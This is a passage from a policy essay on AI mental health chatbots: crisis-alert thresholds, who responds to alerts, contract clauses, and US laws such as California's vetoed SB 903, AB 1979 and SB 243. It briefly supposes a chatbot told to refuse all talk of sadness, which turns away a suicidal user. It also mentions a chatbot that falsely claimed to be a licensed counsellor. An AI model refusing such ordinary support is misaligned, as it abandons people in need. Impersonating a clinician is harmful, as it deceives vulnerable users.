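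Slingshot ran into this problem in its own audit. In September 2025, the judge checked each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed those it flagged at least once. Of the 276 conversations they read, 45 (16%) had been flagged correctly. The clinicians couldn't keep up with the work, so in December they reviewed only conversations flagged at least three times. Of the 68 they read, 35 (51%) had been flagged correctly. The stricter rule would also have caught all three failures found in September, though three is a small sample.

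A stricter threshold usually makes the detector miss more people. In the invented example, suppose it lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 99.5%. Reviewers would then get about 900 alerts instead of 5,450, and 45% of them would be true, but the detector would miss 100 people instead of 25.

The response should depend on how strong the evidence of risk is. The chatbot can ask all 5,450 people directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves and show them a crisis number, which takes almost no effort and does little harm to someone who was joking. Their answers can then help decide which conversations a clinician reads first. Calling a parent or the police should require much stronger evidence, because a mistaken call could frighten a family or teach a teenager never to mention suicide again.

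### Who answers the alert?

The consumer apps that Common Sense Media tested responded to a detected crisis by ending the conversation or telling the user to seek help. One app repeatedly urged testers to contact a crisis line but never gave a number. Wysa's *Privacy & Terms (child-friendly version)* explains that in an emergency Wysa stops the conversation and provides helplines. Someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may feel cut off when the conversation ends.

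The school-based services had people ready to respond to a crisis. Sonar's AI suggests replies to trained coaches, who send every message themselves under the supervision of licensed clinicians. When testers simulated crises involving psychosis or disordered eating, a staff member called the emergency contact within 15 minutes while the coach kept talking to the student. Alongside uses a chatbot, but its staff also followed up simulated crises with a guardian and the school.

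These were a handful of simulations, and Sonar has no peer-reviewed trial. A Sonar coach handles about 15 active conversations at a time on average, and sometimes 30 or more within an hour, so the response might be slower on a busy evening. Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a busy school counsellor could easily have skipped it. Still, a prompt phone call is a far stronger safeguard than a hotline number.

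This protection depends on an institution that knows who the user is and whom to call, so an anonymous app can't contact a user's family. Earkick offered users a partial solution, a panic button for calling someone they trusted, but they had to set it up before a crisis and be willing to press it during one.

### Agreements that would change behaviour

Most clauses in these agreements restrict what users may do. The agreements would protect users better if they also committed the company to something an outsider could check.

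| Usual clause | Stronger clause | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not for use in a crisis | The company tests crisis detection before every release, including in long conversations, and publishes misses and false alarms | An outsider repeats the test |
| The system may detect risks | A named service reviews alerts within a stated time, day and night | Simulated crises and published response times |
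| Not a substitute for therapy | The same description appears in the app's name, advertising and terms | Compare them |
| Users must be 13 or over | The app checks age before the first conversation | Test accounts with a child's age |
| The service may change or end | Users get notice, a copy of their records and a referral | Records of what happened at the last change |

Some of the tools for these checks already exist. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared VERA-MH's automated scoring with clinicians' ratings. Its code, simulated conversations and ratings are public, so a buyer could run the test without relying on the company. Slides presented to the FDA, *Evaluating Use of Large Language Models for Therapy*, call for open benchmarks and a ban on advertising general-purpose models as therapists. However, a company could train its chatbot to pass a public test,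 so a buyer would also need regular audits of real conversations and new test cases that the developer hasn't seen.

The clause on closing a service is important. Earkick and Youper, which together reported more than three million users, both disappeared from app stores in April 2026. According to Common Sense Media, their users got no warning and no referral to other care.

The agreement would also need consequences for broken promises. If a company promises that a person will review alerts within 15 minutes and nobody does, a line saying the app isn't for emergencies shouldn't shield the company from liability. The cap on damages also shouldn't apply when the company fails to provide a safeguard it promised.

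An individual user can only accept the terms or close the app, but a school or health service can negotiate them. Where an institution supplies Wysa, its contract with the company overrides the user's agreement if the two conflict, so the institution can insist on better terms and stop paying if Wysa breaks them.

App stores and model providers have the most leverage to protect people who download an app on their own, because they can remove the app or cut off the model it runs on. Apple and Google let developers determine their own age ratings by filling in a questionnaire. Youper's makers designed it for adults, but its App Store rating was for ages nine and over.

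## Where does the law draw the line between support and substitution?

App stores and model providers can choose whether to act against a bad therapy app unless a law requires them to. In the United States, states pass most laws about AI therapy because they license therapists. Some of these laws restrict who may provide therapy, others restrict what a company may claim about its chatbot, and others let companies sell mental health chatbots if they follow certain rules.

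### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, the strictest of the early laws. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy under the act, and companies may not offer it to the public through AI alone. Therapists may use AI for administration and for "supplementary support", such as preparing notes. They may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions or make independent decisions about treatment. They must also review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

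The Illinois law requires more than a responsible clinician. If a chatbot conducts the sessions and a clinician reviews its summaries every week, the clinician is responsible for the patient, but the arrangement still breaks the law because the AI talks to the patient.

Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care or calling it a therapist. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do something that would count as such care if a person did it. A general-purpose chatbot can legally have the same conversation with a depressed user because it wasn't programmed specifically for therapy.

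Utah's HB 452 instead permits mental health chatbots. The company must tell users that the chatbot is AI before they first use it, when they return after more than a week, and whenever they ask. It may not sell their identifiable health information, and the law limits advertising to them. A company that files a written safety policy with the state gets a partial legal defence.

A company selling a chatbot to treat depression could therefore operate in Utah with the right disclosures, but would probably break the law in Illinois and Nevada. A count of states that have "banned AI therapy" means little without the wording of each law.

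### What California's bill would have let therapists delegate

California came close to enacting a more detailed law, SB 903, which state senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Assembly passed it 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. In a press release from his office, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, Padilla said that AI could be a therapist's tool but "cannot be the professional itself".

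Under the bill's final text, anyone providing psychotherapy could use AI only to assist with two kinds of work. Administrative support meant tasks such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. Supplementary support included preparing notes, analysing data on a patient's progress and finding referrals, as long as a licensed professional remained responsible for all clinical decisions and communications.

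Neither kind could involve "psychotherapeutic communication", which meant any interaction in a clinical or professional setting to diagnose or treat a mental health problem. The bill required a licensed professional's "review and approval" for certain tasks outside these two kinds.

| What the AI does | Would SB 903 have allowed it? |
| --- | --- |
| Reminds a patient of her appointment | Yes |
| Transcribes a session | Yes, if the patient consents |
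| Drafts a note from the therapist's own jottings | Yes, without the patient's consent |
| Suggests a diagnosis | Only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it |
| Scores a PHQ-9 and sends the result to a clinician | Yes |
| Decides from the score how soon she needs an appointment | Only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it |
| Guides her through a CBT exercise as part of treatment | Only with a licensed professional's review and approval, or if federal regulators have cleared the tool and it complies with HIPAA |

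The bill didn't define "review and approval", and whether it allowed the CBT exercise depends on the definition. If a therapist had to approve each message, the bill would have allowed a copilot like the one at the Indian helpline, but not a homework chatbot that replies at midnight. If she could approve the exercise in advance and read a summary later, the bill would have allowed most of what Kabrel and colleagues propose.

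The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers and counsellors, raised a similar problem in its *Bill Analysis* (2026). It thought apps that teach CBT skills could help patients who are also seeing a therapist, and suggested that Padilla consider whether the bill should explicitly permit these apps, and with what safeguards. Its staff thought the July version still left unclear whether the bill permitted them, unless they counted as self-help materials.

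The bill exempted publicly available self-help materials that did not claim to offer psychotherapy. A stress app that anyone could download might therefore have been exempt, but the same app would have been subject to the rules once a therapist assigned it to a depressed patient and monitored her progress, even though the bill was meant to encourage supervision.

The board also noticed that the bill explicitly required a professional to review AI's analysis of patient data, but not the notes AI prepared. A therapist would still have been responsible for her notes, and would have had to approve any diagnosis in them.

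### Why accepting the terms was not consent

Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, a therapist would have had to tell the patient, explain the specific purpose, and get the patient's explicit consent. The patient could have consented aloud or in writing, and could have withdrawn consent later. A patient who refused would have kept the right to care.

Closing a pop-up did not count as consent, nor did accepting general terms of use that mixed a description of AI with unrelated information. Suppose a new patient signed a 12-page registration form with a paragraph about AI on page nine. Her signature would not have allowed the clinic to record her. If her therapist had asked, "May I use software to transcribe this session and draft my notes?" and documented her agreement, that would have been enough.

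The Board of Behavioral Sciences wanted consent in writing because spoken consent is harder to prove. It had already received a complaint about a therapist who used AI to write notes without the client's consent. SB 903 would have covered that case only if the software had recorded or transcribed the session. A therapist who pasted her own typed notes into a chatbot would not have needed consent under the bill, though she would still have had to follow the state's medical confidentiality law.

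### From a ban on AI therapists to rules for clinics

SB 903 started out much closer to the Illinois law, whose name it shared. According to its official summary, the original bill would have banned offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. Senator Steve Padilla's office said each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

Amendments in April replaced the ban with rules for licensed professionals, and the civil penalties with enforcement by licensing boards. A later version added a narrower rule that barred companies from advertising psychotherapy if they provided it through companion chatbots.

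By June, the bill defined "use of artificial intelligence" as administrative and supplementary support, and based some of its restrictions on that definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this implied no restriction on handing psychotherapy over to AI entirely. The July amendments removed the definition and stated instead that providers could use AI "only to assist".

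The same amendments loosened other parts of the bill. The June version had banned AI outright from making independent therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions and triaging patients. The July version allowed all of these with a professional's review and approval.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of psychotherapy. According to a California Legislature analysis, the spring version covered services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's condition. The final text left out "improve", so a company could have argued that its chatbot only helped people with depression feel better and did not provide psychotherapy.

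### Was AI therapy already illegal?

The state's associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored the bill, along with the National Union of Healthcare Workers, the union in the dispute with Kaiser Permanente. School psychologists, the state PTA and the California labour federation also supported it. At the July hearing, the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association, the Chamber of Commerce, the technology group TechNet and the telehealth company Teladoc opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

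The hospital and medical associations jointly argued that existing law prohibited psychotherapy by AI, because nobody may provide or advertise a licensed service without a licence. They thought additional rules could have unintended consequences.

There is already a good deal of law on this question. California bars people from practising psychology, family therapy or clinical counselling without a licence. In 2025, after lawsuits over chatbots that posed as therapists, it also passed AB 489. Since January 2026, the law has prohibited companies from advertising or designing an AI system in a way that implies its advice comes from a licensed health professional. The Character.ai chatbot that claimed to be a licensed counsellor would clearly violate it.

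A company can obey AB 489 and still sell AI therapy. If it advertises "CBT for depression, delivered entirely by AI", nobody would think a licensed person was giving the advice. The company might still be breaking older laws against unlicensed practice, but legislators wrote those laws with people in mind, and the company could argue that a program doesn't practise a profession. In a letter to federal regulators in late 2024, APA wrote that chatbots might be escaping licensing laws and that there was a "compelling legal argument" for applying the same prohibitions to them, which suggests the matter was not settled.

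SB 903 would have drawn a clearer line by allowing a company providing psychotherapy to use AI only to assist, even if it described the product honestly.

Older enforcement powers also fit software badly. The Board of Behavioral Sciences can fine someone up to $5,000 for practising without a licence. If a board has good reason to think that someone is advertising unlicensed services, it can order them to stop and to disconnect the phone number in the advertisement. These powers may work against a fake therapist with an office, but a chatbot company with users worldwide doesn't need a phone number, and a $5,000 fine is unlikely to deter it.

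There is little sign that boards have used these powers against chatbots. The Board of Behavioral Sciences reported only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year, and the three it described were all about human therapists. One had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and another had used AI to guide what she did during a session. The number of complaints may understate the problems, since a chatbot's user may not know that a licensing board exists. In April 2026, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) noted that chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists remained a concern despite the recent legislation.

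SB 903 would not have solved the enforcement problem by itself. The board asked who would investigate a chatbot that provided therapy without naming any profession, since the Medical Board, the Board of Psychology and the Board of Registered Nursing also had a claim to jurisdiction. Under the final text, the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs would have chosen a board when jurisdiction was unclear. Boards could have sought court orders to stop violations, but the text no longer included the specific $10,000 penalty.

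On balance, the associations were right about chatbots falsely presented as licensed, but they were probably too confident about those identified as software.

### Would the bill have blocked useful screening?

The associations also objected that the bill would restrict AI tools that direct patients to "the right care at the right time". This was a fair criticism of the June text, which banned AI from assessing how urgently someone needed psychotherapy.

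The final text settled part of the question. AI could schedule appointments without a professional's approval. It could also give someone a standard questionnaire, score it by the usual rules and send the result to a licensed professional. But it could not use the answers or score to assess the person's condition, advise her about it, or decide how urgent her need was.

If a woman had scored 14 on the PHQ-9 on a clinic's website, the software would have been allowed to send her score to a clinician, but not to tell her by itself that she had moderate depression or put her in a four-week queue instead of a two-week one. The English provider Everyturn used questionnaire scores from a chatbot to book shorter assessments for milder cases. In California, software that made such decisions would have needed a professional's approval.

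Approval need not take long in routine cases. If a clinician spends two minutes checking each recommendation, 1,000 referrals a month take about 33 hours. Assessments at Everyturn were 12.7 minutes shorter for people who came through the chatbot, so a two-minute check would use up about a sixth of the time saved. The clinic would still save time unless the clinician had to repeat the whole assessment to verify the recommendation.

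Urgent cases are harder. The last question on the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Suppose the woman answers at two in the morning that she has such thoughts nearly every day. The clinic would want the software to show her a crisis number at once and wake the clinician on call. But the software would then be using her answer to judge urgency, which the questionnaire exception does not allow.

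Another exception let AI recommend that someone who expressed serious mental health concerns talk to a licensed professional. This might have covered giving a patient the crisis number, but probably not moving her to the front of the queue. A clinic could have shown the number to everybody, or a clinician could have approved a rule in advance, if that counted as review and approval. The bill should have settled this explicitly, because a delay could be fatal.

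The bill might also not have covered some of the triage that therapists complain about. It defined AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, which a questionnaire with fixed scoring rules arguably doesn't do. If the "algorithm" at Kaiser Permanente was such a questionnaire, the bill's limits on AI might not have applied to it, even though the union that objected to the algorithm was one of the bill's sponsors.

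### The veto

According to Azra Bihorac's commentary *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Newsom objected in his veto message to how broad the restrictions were, including the need for direct approval of routine screening decisions. He invited further work on protecting professional judgement without all of the bill's requirements. On this account, the hospitals' concern about screening still mattered after the August amendments, though this doesn't show that their lobbying caused the veto.

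Newsom vetoed that bill but signed a broader California health care bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. AB 1979 also requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when software informs a patient's care, and it extends medical confidentiality rules to health care chatbots.

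AB 1979 therefore does part of what SB 903 was meant to do, because it stops a clinic from simply handing its therapists' licensed work to a chatbot. But California did not get SB 903's specific consent rule for recordings, its list of tasks a therapist may delegate, or its ban on advertising companion chatbots as psychotherapy.

### When the employer chooses the software

SB 903 also took an unusual approach to who is responsible when a clinician uses a tool she didn't choose. A clinic might require its therapists to use a note-taking program that labels patients' emotions from their voices, with no way for a therapist to turn this feature off. Under the bill, the program could not detect emotions without a licensed professional's review and approval.

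Under the bill, the licensing board could not have disciplined her if she could not comply because of how the program worked. Her employer would have been responsible for deploying the program lawfully and directing her to use it properly. She would still have been responsible for what she could control, such as reading a note before signing it.

Holding the employer responsible is fairer than holding a therapist responsible for software she can't change. But licensing boards mainly have power over licence holders, and the Board of Behavioral Sciences warned that it was unclear who would have jurisdiction over employers. The bill might therefore have protected the therapist without making it easy to penalise the clinic.

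On the same day, Newsom vetoed a related bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding AI recommendations. It would also have limited a defendant's ability to avoid liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. His veto message did not mention the liability provision.

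The objection about expertise is reasonable, but clinicians can still be pressured to accept the software's ratings. Suppose a triage clinician overrules the software in one case in five, and her manager tells her to keep up with her colleagues, who rarely overrule it. AB 1979 requires the clinic to take reasonable steps to preserve her judgement, but if she loses shifts for exercising that judgement, she has to rely on more general employment law. If she gives in and a patient dies, she may have to explain why she approved the software's rating.

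### Approval as an alternative to a ban

Licensing laws determine who can provide treatment, while medical device laws determine whether a product is safe and effective enough to sell. In the US, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. The company usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software is about as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. If no similar device exists, the company can ask the FDA to assess the software as a new type of device.

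Kabrel and colleagues accept Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression, as an unsupervised tool. The FDA cleared it in 2024 for adults who already take an antidepressant. Because its programme is fixed, patients should get much the same treatment that the FDA reviewed.

A generative chatbot is harder to assess because it can respond differently to every user, and an update to the underlying model can change its behaviour. An FDA advisory committee discussed such products in November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

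SB 903 would have combined licensing with device approval. A tool that complied with HIPAA and had FDA approval or clearance for direct therapeutic conversation could have talked to patients without a professional approving what it wrote. The June version also exempted every FDA-authorised tool from the whole bill. Legislators deleted that exemption in July because it made the narrower one redundant.

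A company with a good product is better off under an approval requirement than a ban, because it can use evidence to enter the market. Requiring approval also fits the argument that autonomous AI should be available once trials show that it works. But a trial of a few hundred people can't rule out rare deaths, so regulators would have to keep collecting reports of harm after approval and be willing to withdraw a product.

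Approval can also take longer than a company can wait. Woebot shut down its consumer app, which had about 1.5 million users, in 2025. The Assembly committee attributes the closure to problems with the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation and to competition from large language models such as ChatGPT. Woebot's makers presented it as a way to deliver CBT. OpenAI didn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment, so it could compete for the same users without seeking that authorisation.

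Regulating products by their stated purpose therefore puts the heaviest burden on companies that openly say they want to treat people. If Woebot's users moved to ChatGPT, the rules may have left some of them with a less predictable chatbot. But abolishing the rules would let companies sell untested treatments.

The EU and the UK also generally treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness, so a company may avoid the medical device rules by claiming only that its app supports wellness. The EU's AI Act separately requires companies to ensure that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. That requirement also covers general-purpose chatbots, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the chatbots give good advice.

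### Chatbots that never claim to offer therapy

A man at home might tell ChatGPT that he has been depressed since losing his job. Over several weeks, it might help him challenge his negative thoughts and plan his days. A therapist who did this would need a licence. But OpenAI hasn't advertised therapy or built the chatbot specifically for treatment, and the chatbot hasn't claimed to be a therapist.

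Nevada's ban on specifically programmed systems would probably not apply to him. SB 903 probably would not have applied either, because its definition of psychotherapeutic communication required a clinical or professional setting. He may get much the same help from ChatGPT as from a therapy app, but these laws restrict only the therapy app.

Extending licensing rules to cases like his would be difficult. If any helpful reply to a depressed person counted as therapy, a company might tell its chatbot to refuse to discuss sadness at all. Someone who finally admits to feeling suicidal could then get a refusal, which is among the worst possible responses.

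Laws on companion chatbots avoid this problem by regulating how a chatbot interacts with users, whatever the company calls it. California's SB 243, a 2025 law that Padilla also wrote, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general-purpose chatbot could meet this definition if none of the law's exceptions applies.

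Under SB 243, companies must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must tell the user that the chatbot is AI and regularly remind them to take a break. Someone who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Unlike most rules enforced by licensing boards, the law lets users act without waiting for an official to take up their case.

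Newsom has been more willing to sign protections for children than broad limits on chatbots. In October 2025 he vetoed a bill on minors' use of chatbots. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that he feared its restrictions could unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots entirely, and that he promised to develop a new bill the following year. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf.

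An unemployed man of 45 gets much less from these laws. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, SB 243 requires OpenAI to have a procedure for responding when he mentions suicide. But that procedure may never apply if he spends a year talking to ChatGPT without mentioning suicide while a treatable depression gets worse.
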